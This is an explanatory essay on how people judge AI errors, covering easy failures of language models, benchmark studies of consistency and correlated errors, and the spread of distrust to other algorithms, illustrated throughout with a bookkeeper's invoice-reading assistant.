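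The experiment clearly shows that the strangeness of an error affects people's estimates even when the answer is equally useful. It is weaker evidence that the larger drop was a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that strange failures need not indicate low quality, because Dewey measures similarity between texts differently from people and most of its answers are very useful. But a high average doesn't show whether chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food also fail more often on other questions. Testing that would require comparing several chatbots, or several versions of Dewey.

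There is also a practical reason to worry less about the stranger answer, the one about baby food. A parent will discard it at once, but might spend some time on the advice about installing the seat before noticing that it doesn't help.

### When easy errors did not lower bids

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find the same pattern in what people would pay to use an AI, though they had expected to. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to more complex layouts with forks. Depending on the group, the tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

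Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price and sold them the chance at that price if their bid was at least that high. Under this rule, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the chance is worth to them.

More errors lowered the bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard diagrams bid 25, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

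This result seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, but the Rasch model can reconcile the two. Everyone in the study by Anthis and colleagues saw the tool attempt the same ten diagrams. A Rasch observer who had seen the full set would count only the tool's errors and ignore which diagrams it got wrong, even if she ranked the diagrams entirely by human difficulty. Participants also saw a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors, just before they bid. But in Dreyfuss and Raux's math experiment, each person saw a single new answer, to either an easy or a hard problem. There, the Rasch model predicts a larger drop after a failure on an easy problem.

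An average bid could also hide a reaction to the pattern of errors. The new diagrams ranged from easy to hard, so someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple ones could sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones, and her average might not change.

Anthis and colleagues suggest instead that people may not mind an AI making un-humanlike errors if the pattern is easy to learn, as it is with a calculator. They also suggest that learning to expect errors on the simplest diagrams is about as easy as learning to expect them on the most complex. They plan to test this explanation by making the pattern harder to spot.

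Some of their other results suggest projection. A questionnaire asked about AI in general, including whether it makes people more productive. Expectations changed less favorably from before the study among people who had seen easy errors than among those who had not. The reported p-value of 0.036 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. An exploratory analysis also found that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while heavier consumers of such material did not. If other studies replicate this, people may project less once they have learned that AI makes odd mistakes.

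### Errors that are easy to see and errors that are dangerous

People may also react more to easy errors because they notice more of them. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), people judged invented classifiers that sorted shoppers' sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. Three were right 73 percent of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on sentences that nobody could classify, such as a wish to buy a cheap new one. The easier the sentences a classifier got wrong, the less accurate people thought it was.

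These participants were estimating how often a classifier had been right on answers they had already seen, so the correct estimate was 73 percent in all three cases. But they could recognize a mistake only if they knew the right answer themselves. Papenmeier and colleagues predicted the result for this reason, expecting people to notice fewer mistakes on harder sentences. People also rated a classifier that made no mistakes as less accurate when its sentences included difficult and impossible ones, which suggests that they marked it down where its correct answer differed from their own. None of this requires any theory about the classifier's ability. (Easy errors may also stick in the memory better, which would be a further cause.)

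The harm an error could cause can similarly be confounded with how easy the task was. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), 33 participants viewed sequences of images in which a simulated AI highlighted the people it had detected near railway tracks, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95 when the AI detected everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain sight.

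The extra penalty for an easy miss was therefore about 12 points, much less than the 29 points for missing someone hard to see. The position of the missed person mattered more than either. The rating was 82 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person far away and clear of the track, and 36 when it missed one on the track just ahead of the train. Müller had told participants that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it couldn't assess danger.

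Danger may account for part of the 12 points. People who are hard to see tend to be far away, where the train still has time to brake, so a harsher rating for missing someone in plain sight could be a reasonable response to the risk. Another possible cause, which Müller points out, is that in many of the easy misses the AI lost a person it had already detected, which looks strange however visible the person is. Her participants gave ratings but didn't estimate how often the AI would fail, so the experiment can't show that they thought an easy miss meant the system was less able.

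### When to judge a machine by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A typical user knows very little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, so human performance may be the best guide she has. She could instead learn how well the AI does each kind of task separately, but that takes many more observations, and in the meantime she may not use an AI that would help her.

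In an appendix, they derive how much someone should project if she starts from human difficulty and then receives imperfect evidence about what is difficult for the AI:

λ = (error in the evidence)² ÷ [(error in the evidence)² + (typical gap between human and AI difficulty)²]

If human and AI difficulty typically differ by 1 unit, and the user's evidence about the AI is off by about 2 units, λ should be 4/5, and she is right to rely mainly on human difficulty. With 16 times as many independent observations, the error in her evidence shrinks to half a unit, and λ should fall to 1/5. If she instead has reason to expect a typical gap of 4 units, λ should be about 1/5 from the start.

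Projection is thus a sensible default for a new user, but it becomes an error if the user keeps it after seeing that it doesn't fit. In these experiments, the participants who gave everything to Morgan after 60 rounds come closest to that error, although 30 problems of each kind is a fairly noisy sample. The participants who saw one failed math problem had much less reason to stop using human difficulty as a guide.

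The bookkeeper already has 201 direct observations of how the assistant reads plain totals. She needs projection only to judge what the misreading implies about other work, such as crumpled receipts or handwritten notes. She wouldn't give crumpled receipts to a clerk who really couldn't read a plain total. She can draw the same conclusion about the assistant only if documents that are harder for people are also harder for it. If she does, then to be consistent she must also give the assistant extra credit for correctly reading any receipt she could hardly read herself.

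She could also test the assumption on 100 crumpled receipts whose totals she knows. If the assistant gets many of them wrong, what people find difficult is probably a useful guide to its errors. If it reads all 100 correctly, the $48,000 figure probably didn't come from a general weakness at reading, and she should look for a more specific cause, such as the decimal comma in the earlier example.

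## Whether language models' easy failures predict their other failures

Researchers have run much larger versions of the bookkeeper's test with crumpled receipts, mostly on language models. Their results bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether models that fail easy tasks are worse overall than models that don't. The other is whether a single model of known accuracy is more likely to fail other tasks if it has failed an easy one.

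### Two questions with different answers

Suppose a strong model fails 2 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, while a weak model fails 10 percent and 50 percent. A user has one of the two, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. If it fails an easy task,

Pr(weak model | fails an easy task) = 10% ÷ (10% + 2%) ≈ 83%

That answers the question about comparing models. To answer the question about one model, she has to hold the model fixed and compare two other probabilities:

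Pr(strong model fails a hard task | it failed an easy one)

Pr(strong model fails a hard task | it passed an easy one)

These may be equal, or they may differ because the strong model's failures cluster. Suppose it fails 11 percent of easy tasks and 55 percent of hard ones in one topic out of ten, and 1 percent and 5 percent in the other nine. On average, it still fails 2 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones.

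| What the user knows | Chance of failing the hard task after passing the easy one | After failing the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| It could be either model | 29% | 43% |
| It is the strong model, and its failures are unrelated | 10% | 10% |
| It is the strong model, its failures cluster by topic, and both tasks share a topic | 9.5% | 32.5% |
| The same, but the topics of the two tasks are unrelated | 10% | 10% |

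In the first row, the easy failure matters only because it helps the user work out which model she has. Once she knows, it matters only if failures cluster and the next task is in the same cluster. The bookkeeper's 200 checks already give her a fair idea of how accurate her assistant is on plain totals, so how much the failure matters to her depends mostly on whether her next task is in the same cluster.

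### No level of difficulty is free of errors

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. They scored each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, using people's estimates of how often a person would fail it. They wanted to measure difficulty concordance, the extent to which a model's errors fall on the items that people find difficult.

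In the 2024 study, nearly every model's accuracy fell clearly on nearly every task as the problems got harder for humans. This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that difficulty for humans hardly predicted ChatGPT 3.5's math errors. The results may differ because the 2024 study covered a wider range of difficulty. Its additions ran from one digit to 100 digits and its anagrams from 3 letters to 20, while Dreyfuss and Raux took all their problems from one test for schoolchildren.

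But the models also failed some of the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60 percent right at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear improvement on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail when a user asks them to add 3913 and 92. The same model may get the sum right if the user types it with a plus sign.

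If two models fail easy tasks equally often, a failure on an easy task doesn't show which model it came from, even if one is much better at hard tasks. So when developers improve a model mainly on hard tasks, its remaining easy failures become a poorer guide to how capable it is.

The study didn't cover models that reason at length before answering. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, reports that the researchers saw the same mismatch in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both companies have since replaced these models.

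### Solving the harder problem and failing the easier one

An easy failure looks most damning when the same model has just solved a harder version of the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built a test called ConsisEval to measure how often this happens. It pairs each easy problem with a harder one that requires everything the easy one does and more. For example, the easy problem asks how many bedrooms are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. GPT-4 drafted the harder problems and human annotators checked them. The pairs cover math, code and following instructions.

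The consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy problem, given that it has solved the hard one:

consistency score = Pr(easy right | hard right)

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2 percent. In theory, a person should score 100 percent apart from careless slips, though the researchers didn't test any people.

A model can get a high score simply by solving most easy problems. In code, GPT-4 Turbo solved 88.1 percent of the easy problems whose harder partner it had solved, but it also solved 85.5 percent of the easy problems overall. Yang and colleagues estimate that a model of the same ability could have scored at most about 93.0 percent. GPT-4 Turbo's score was therefore about a third of the way from 85.5 percent, which would show no relationship, to the highest score they thought plausible. Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model, scored about four-fifths of the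 way up its own range, so its failures followed the order of difficulty more closely.

The bookkeeper needs the reverse probability, because she starts from an easy failure. It follows from the published figures:

Pr(hard right | easy wrong) = hard accuracy × (1 − consistency score) ÷ (1 − easy accuracy)

For GPT-4 Turbo in code, this is 0.808 × 0.119 ÷ 0.145, or about 66 percent. The table gives the chance of failure instead.

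| Type of problem | GPT-4 Turbo fails the hard problem after solving the easy one | After failing the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 17% | 34% |
| Following instructions | 19% | 61% |
| Math | 7% | 22% |

An easy failure therefore doubled or tripled the chance that GPT-4 Turbo would fail the related hard problem. Yet in code and math, even after failing the easy problem, the model was more likely to solve the harder one than to fail it. The paired problems also share most of their content, so the link is probably weaker between tasks that have less in common. The math figures are rough because the model failed fewer than 4 percent of 298 easy problems.

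In code, the 19 models tested in ConsisEval rank in almost the same order on the easy problems as on the hard ones, so a model that fails many easy problems is very likely to be worse at hard ones too. A single easy failure is weaker evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 13.1 percent of the easy math problems and GPT-4 Turbo failed 3.8 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. The ratio was higher on the hard math problems, at about 4.8, whereas the Rasch model predicts a higher ratio on easy problems when a weak test taker is compared with a strong one. In code, both ratios were about 2. For these two models, failing an easy problem was therefore no stronger evidence of being the weaker model than failing a hard one.

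Yang and colleagues found various causes in the cases where GPT-4 did worse on the easy problem. It was distracted by an irrelevant detail, used Thursday's figure after working out that it needed Tuesday's, gave the cost of tickets when the question asked for the cost of travel, counted from the wrong day, or made a mistake solving an equation. Most of these look like careless mistakes by someone who knows the method. The researchers say that the deeper reasons remain unclear.

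### What people expect after seeing one answer

Users rarely have tables like these, so they generalize from the answers they happen to see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) define the human generalization function as how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task.

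For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They seem to have treated most failures as limited to the question the model got wrong. The researchers then trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's minds and used it to choose more pairs of that kind. For random pairs, the program's predicted chance of a change averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, it predicted that a correct answer to a basic color question would hardly affect people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to lower them.

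Those reactions aren't clearly mistaken. The participants didn't know which model they were judging, so an easy failure was partly evidence that the model was weak, as in the first row of the earlier table. The same reaction would be harder to defend from someone who had used the model for a year.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether eight models performed as people would expect, using their program to predict those expectations. GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight for a user who would rely on a model whenever she thought it more likely right than wrong. It matched them worst for a user who needed to be 99 percent sure, scoring 0.379 compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The researchers conclude that a few good answers from a large model can make people overconfident about its other answers.

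The difference is small, and the measure gives GPT-4 almost no credit for making fewer mistakes, because at the 99 percent threshold the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong. The more useful result is that, on average, people would have given GPT-4 a better than 60 percent chance of success on the questions it got wrong, and the figure for Alpaca was about the same. Seeing one answer to another question had done little to help them predict where either model would fail.

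### Predicting failures from what a task requires

Since 2024, researchers have become better at predicting which questions a model will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, replaced the single scale of human difficulty with 18 scales. Each rates, from 0 to 5 or more, how much of one thing a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o rated 16,108 test questions using written rubrics, and its ratings agreed well with those of a small group of people. The researchers then tested 15 models on the questions and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

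The ratings help distinguish failures that look alike but have different causes. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on OlymMATH Easy, a set of competition math problems. GPQA required less reasoning, but the model did worse on it because it required a lot of scientific knowledge. Anyone who attributed its GPQA failures to poor reasoning would have mispredicted where else it would fail.

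In the preprint of the same study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used these ratings in a simple statistical program to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They scored the program by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. The average AUROC was about 0.84 for questions like those in the program's training data, 0.81 for new kinds of task and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Using only a model's average accuracy gives 0.5, the same as guessing at random, because the average is the same for every question.

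Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that its method predicts whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will answer a question correctly with about 88 percent accuracy. Those models got about 70 percent of the questions right, so always predicting success would have been about 70 percent accurate. The method's ratings therefore improve the predictions a good deal, but they leave many failures unexplained.

These results partly support people who judge a model by the difficulty of a task, provided they use the right kind of difficulty. They also mean that when a model fails a task whose ratings implied a 95 percent chance of success, either the failure was one of the expected 5 percent or the ratings missed something that made the task hard for the model. The user has a reason to revise her view of the model's abilities only in the second case.

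### Failures far below a model's limit

Even a model whose abilities are well described sometimes fails tasks far easier than the hardest ones it can do. The same small DeepSeek model had abilities of between 4.2 and 4.5 on three scales of reasoning, while a typical problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, requires only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. The model still got 9.5 percent of GSM8K wrong. Some of these failures may be due to faulty questions and automatic grading, which affect the results, according to the preprint.

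A model may also fail long tasks because of the same occasional slips that are embarrassing on short ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that ten simple additions in one exercise are harder to get all right than one, though they require no more mathematical ability. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without an error about 90 percent of the time and 100 steps about 37 percent of the time.

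METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 percent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is necessarily shorter. The gap between the two shows how quickly failures become rarer as tasks get shorter.

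Suppose that one model has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and an 80 percent horizon of one hour. Its odds of success are then 1 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at one hour. On the kind of curve METR fits, the odds double each time the length of the task halves:

odds of success = 240 ÷ length of the task in minutes

This model would fail about one in 17 tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and one in 241 that take a minute. We should expect about four failures in 1,000 one-minute tasks, and none of them would be a reason to doubt the four-hour limit.

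Now suppose that a second model has the same 50 percent horizon, but an 80 percent horizon of only 15 minutes. Its odds rise more slowly as tasks get shorter, and it would fail about 6 percent of one-minute tasks, or nearly 15 times as many as the first model. A user who didn't know which of the two she had should therefore take a one-minute failure as strong evidence that she had the second. She would have learned that it was less dependable on short tasks, while her estimate of its typical limit should stay at four hours. (These figures assume that the curve holds for very short tasks, where a few odd failures could make a large difference.)

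*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) as separate from their capability, and argues that more capable agents don't automatically become more reliable. It divides reliability into parts that include consistency when the same task is repeated, robustness when conditions change, and predictability.

### The same request in other words

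Sometimes a model fails one version of a task and passes another that a person would regard as the same. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They expanded each into a set of ten similar prompts by rephrasing it, adding a compatible instruction, or changing a detail such as the number of words. A model passed a set only if it got all ten right.

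GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9 percent of the original prompts, but its score fell by 18.3 percent, to about 78 percent, when it had to pass all ten versions of a prompt. That was the smallest drop among the 46 models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by 54.7 percent. A model's accuracy on the original prompts also predicted its reliability imperfectly. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th in accuracy and 7th in reliability.

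The figures for GPT-5 also show roughly how far its failures were confined to particular versions of a prompt. It would have passed all ten prompts in a set about 66 percent of the time if it had passed each one with an independent probability of 95.9 percent, and 95.9 percent of the time if it had always passed or failed all ten together. The actual figure lies between the two, so failing one version made failing another more likely, but many failures affected only some versions. This comparison assumes that the new prompts were about as hard as the originals. If they were harder, the failures must have been more clustered than the comparison suggests.

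Some of these failures may have had nothing to do with wording, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Dong and colleagues found that the most effective remedy was to have a model produce several answers and reject the bad ones. With this method, the small model Qwen3-4B outperformed the strongest open model in their comparison. The method would hardly have worked if the small model had been unable to do the tasks.

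### Gaps in a skill and local slips

An easy failure is most likely to predict others when the model lacks an ability that many tasks need. Which other tasks it fails depends on how much of that ability each one requires. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the DeepSeek model, whose quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5. A drop to 3 would make the model only slightly worse at grade-school math problems, which typically require a level of 2, but a drop to 1 would make it much worse. A failure on a very easy problem is alarming if it shows that the model's ability is this low, but that is unlikely if the model has a long record of success on similar problems.

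Failures caused by wording or distraction predict other failures much less well, and so do some failures caused by the way a model receives text. Language models read words as tokens, which are often chunks of several letters, so a question about the letters in a word can be hard for a model that understands the word. A user who sees a model miscount letters should expect it to have trouble with anagrams and spelling puzzles, but she has learned little about how well it summarizes a contract.

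Failures in applying a concept are harder to classify. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, most of them from 2024, to define and then use 32 concepts, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40 percent of the time when producing an example and 40 percent of the time when editing one. When judging whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

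Getting the easy part right, the definition, did not reliably predict success on the rest. We can't learn much from the study about whether a wrong definition predicts failure on the rest, because only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, and the researchers measured performance only after correct ones.

A further test suggests that many of these failures reflected inconsistency rather than fixed misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2 percent of the time. A model that contradicts itself may get the next example right, so one failure predicts the next less reliably than it would for a person with a fixed misunderstanding.

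The bookkeeper can use the same idea to find out which kind of failure she has seen. If she gives the assistant the $480 invoice ten more times and it returns $48,000 only once, the error is probably an occasional slip, which could happen on any invoice but is little evidence of what the assistant can do. If it returns $48,000 every time, something about that invoice causes the error. She could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as the position of the total, the amount or the decimal comma suspected earlier, until the error disappears, and then check how many other invoices share that feature. She has new reason to doubt only those invoices.

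## Errors that every copy of a system repeats

If the bookkeeper's AI assistant returns $48,000 every time it reads the $480 invoice, other firms that use the same assistant will probably get $48,000 for that invoice too. A clerk who types two extra zeros makes the mistake in only one office. This difference is a weaker reason than it seems for judging the machine's error more harshly than the clerk's.

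### One invoice at 1,000 firms

Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice to 1,000 firms, and each firm has a 1 percent chance of misreading it. If clerks read it and their mistakes are independent, we should expect 10 errors, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far the number typically falls from its average) of about 3. More than 20 errors would be very unlikely. If all the firms use one assistant that reads the invoice either correctly everywhere or wrongly everywhere, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 99 percent chance of no errors and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. The standard deviation is then about 99.

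Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Let n be the number of firms, p each firm's error rate, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two firms. Then

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

| Correlation between firms' errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance that a second firm errs if the first one has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1% |
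| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 100% |

With this many copies, even a correlation of 0.01 triples the standard deviation.

The bookkeeper's own risk on this invoice is 1 percent in every row. If she cares only about her firm, the copies elsewhere give her no reason to think worse of the assistant. The supplier, the assistant's maker and regulators have more reason to worry, because 1,000 wrong payments in one day may do more than 1,000 times the harm of one.

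### The same invoice elsewhere and other invoices here

A tired clerk may misread a dozen different invoices in an afternoon while clerks in other offices read the same invoices correctly, so one of his errors is a reason to doubt the rest of his work that day. A fault in the AI assistant may instead affect only one kind of invoice, but in every office that uses a copy. One such error is therefore a reason to doubt how any copy reads similar invoices.

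Finding the cause of an error can even be a reason to trust the assistant more on other invoices. Suppose the maker has correctly measured that the assistant misreads about 1 percent of totals. The bookkeeper then finds that it misreads every total with a decimal comma, and about 1 percent of invoices have one. Those invoices account for nearly all of the known errors, so she should now expect an error rate far below 1 percent on the rest.

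Language models can give different answers to the same question, but in one study they repeated their wrong answers almost as consistently as their correct ones. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, repeatedly asked 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They scored how stable the answers were, with 100 meaning that a model always chose the same option. The average score was 94.9 for correct answers and 86.8 for wrong ones.

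Asking again is therefore a weak check. When Wind and colleagues had eight of the models answer each question repeatedly (usually 20 times) and took the most common answer, average accuracy rose only from 79.3 to 80.0 percent. Dong and colleagues had more success with repeated answers, but their method needed a way to recognize and reject the bad ones.

Different models also made these errors on the same questions. On each of the 15 questions with the most errors that could harm a patient, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made such an error.

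### What a clean record is worth when tests are related

If 1,000 copies of the assistant all read the same 200 invoices correctly, and every copy always gives the same answer, they have passed 200 tests between them, not 200,000. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would measure the error rate equally well. If every pair of tests has the same correlation,

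effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.05, the bookkeeper's 200 checks give about as much information as 18 independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million checks give about as much as 100 independent ones, which is the limit however many more are added.

To use this formula, she has to know the correlation, and a record without errors can't reveal whether errors come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out what an assessor can claim if she merely suspects that tests are related. In their model, x is the system's overall failure rate and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The correlation between one run and the next is then

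correlation = (λ − x) ÷ (1 − x)

If the assistant misreads one invoice in 200 and the correlation between its errors is 0.1, the chance that it misreads the next invoice after an error is about 10 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 runs and wants to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000. If she is certain that the runs are independent, every success raises her confidence in the claim. If she has some doubt about independence, and Salako and Zhao choose the least favorable prior that fits her beliefs, her confidence rises at first and then falls, even though the system never fails.

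A system whose runs are perfectly correlated either passes every test or fails every test. If its failure rate is one in 10,000, it has a 99.99 percent chance of passing them all, whether there are ten or a million. A better system, with independent runs and a failure rate of one in 100,000, has only a 37 percent chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row and less than a 0.005 percent chance of passing a million. A long enough clean record is therefore evidence for the worse system. In practice, a clean record may also mean that the tests were all easy or that whoever checked the results missed the failures.

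A very small doubt about whether test runs are independent can greatly weaken the assurance they provide. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the runs are independent, she can be 99 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 5 demands in 100,000. If she starts with a 0.35 percent suspicion that they are positively correlated, she can be 99 percent confident only that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10. This is because the clean record raises her suspicion to about 1 percent, which is all the doubt that 99 percent confidence allows.

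If the software might have no faults, successes never reduce confidence in this way, but they can raise it only up to a limit. An assessor who starts out 70 percent sure that there are no faults and 10 percent sure that runs are positively correlated can't become more than about 87.5 percent confident, however many tests the software passes.

These are worst-case limits, so the bookkeeper shouldn't use them as her best estimates. They show that she needs evidence besides the length of the record, such as knowing that her invoices were varied and that she would have noticed a wrong total. The misreading gives her a little of that evidence, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out perfect correlation. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, an assessor can be more confident after a few failures than after none. But she would need many more successes to reach that confidence, and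 more still if the failures came one after another.

### How often different models fail together

A second assistant from another company would be a good check on the first if the two made unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 349 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time. They would have matched 13 percent of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, with 71 models, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

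Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them. A customer who bought both and compared their answers would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

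Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since models with nothing else in common will tend to pick the same tempting wrong answer. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. Wind and colleagues' results give some idea of that rate. In their four groups of three models, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9 percent of the questions. If each model had erred independently 26.5 percent of the time, the average for all 34 models, all three would have been wrong on only about 1.9 percent of questions, and they would seldom have chosen the same wrong option.

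Giving the 34 models the same reference material from a search raised their average accuracy, but the groups' unanimous errors also rose slightly, to 6.5 percent. Different models can therefore all be wrong because they rely on the same source. On average, a group's majority vote was no more accurate than its best member.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, with 84.3 percent of questions right against 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. If 15 models were each right only 70 percent of the time but made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 95 percent of the time.

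If the bookkeeper's second assistant also returns $48,000, she should be slow to accept the figure, because both assistants may have misread the same decimal comma.

### When many firms use the same model

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) gives the example of a job applicant whose potential employers all use the same hiring algorithm. If the algorithm wrongly scores her low, she can't make up for it by applying elsewhere.

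Kim and colleagues simulated such a job market with 20 language models that scored real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. If all of them used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would pick the same quarter. When each firm used a different model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job rather than victims of a shared error.

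The simulation also shows that reducing correlation doesn't always improve results. Firms hired the best applicants when they used each company's latest model, because those models were more accurate than a random selection, though also more correlated. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because the favored applicants could choose among several offers.

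### Distrust that spreads to other systems

People treat one algorithm's failure as a warning about other algorithms. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care were cut from 56 to 32. One group read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the other that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make similar miscalculations, and the second group rated a person in Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

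In another experiment, participants first learned that 35 to 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. They still expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person (5.44 compared with 4.77). They thought algorithms resemble one another more than people do, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the difference. The effect was just as strong among participants who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge.

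Whether this is a mistake depends on how similar the algorithms are. Suppose Michigan's algorithm gets 70 percent of its calculations wrong, compared with a national average of 37 percent. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Arkansas uses the same software should expect it to get about 47 percent wrong. If she thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that an Arkansas clerk shares the cause of a Michigan clerk's 70 percent error rate, she should expect the Arkansas clerk to get about 39 percent wrong. It would then be entirely rational for her to expect more errors from the Arkansas algorithm than from the clerk.

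Longoni and colleagues think that government systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. They write that people generalize "perhaps unwarrantedly", but leave open whether a bias is responsible. Most of their participants didn't know where the algorithms came from. When the researchers told some of them that the states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the effect disappeared. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. These participants revised their expectations in the same direction as an ideal observer would.

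We can't tell from ratings whether people generalized by the right amount. Every group also read about a failure, so we don't know how much the news stories raised anyone's expectation of errors.

In three of the experiments, participants said they were less willing to apply for a public service after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. But expecting more errors statistically accounted for only about a quarter to a third of this difference. Much of the reluctance may have come from something else, such as a dislike of having an algorithm decide. Evidence that the local system differed from the one that failed might not have removed that part of the reluctance.

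In the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that distrust spreads further after an AI error than after a human one. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That belief could explain why someone expects a system to repeat its own error, but it isn't enough to justify expecting the same error from a different system unless the two have something in common, such as training data, a supplier or a source of information.

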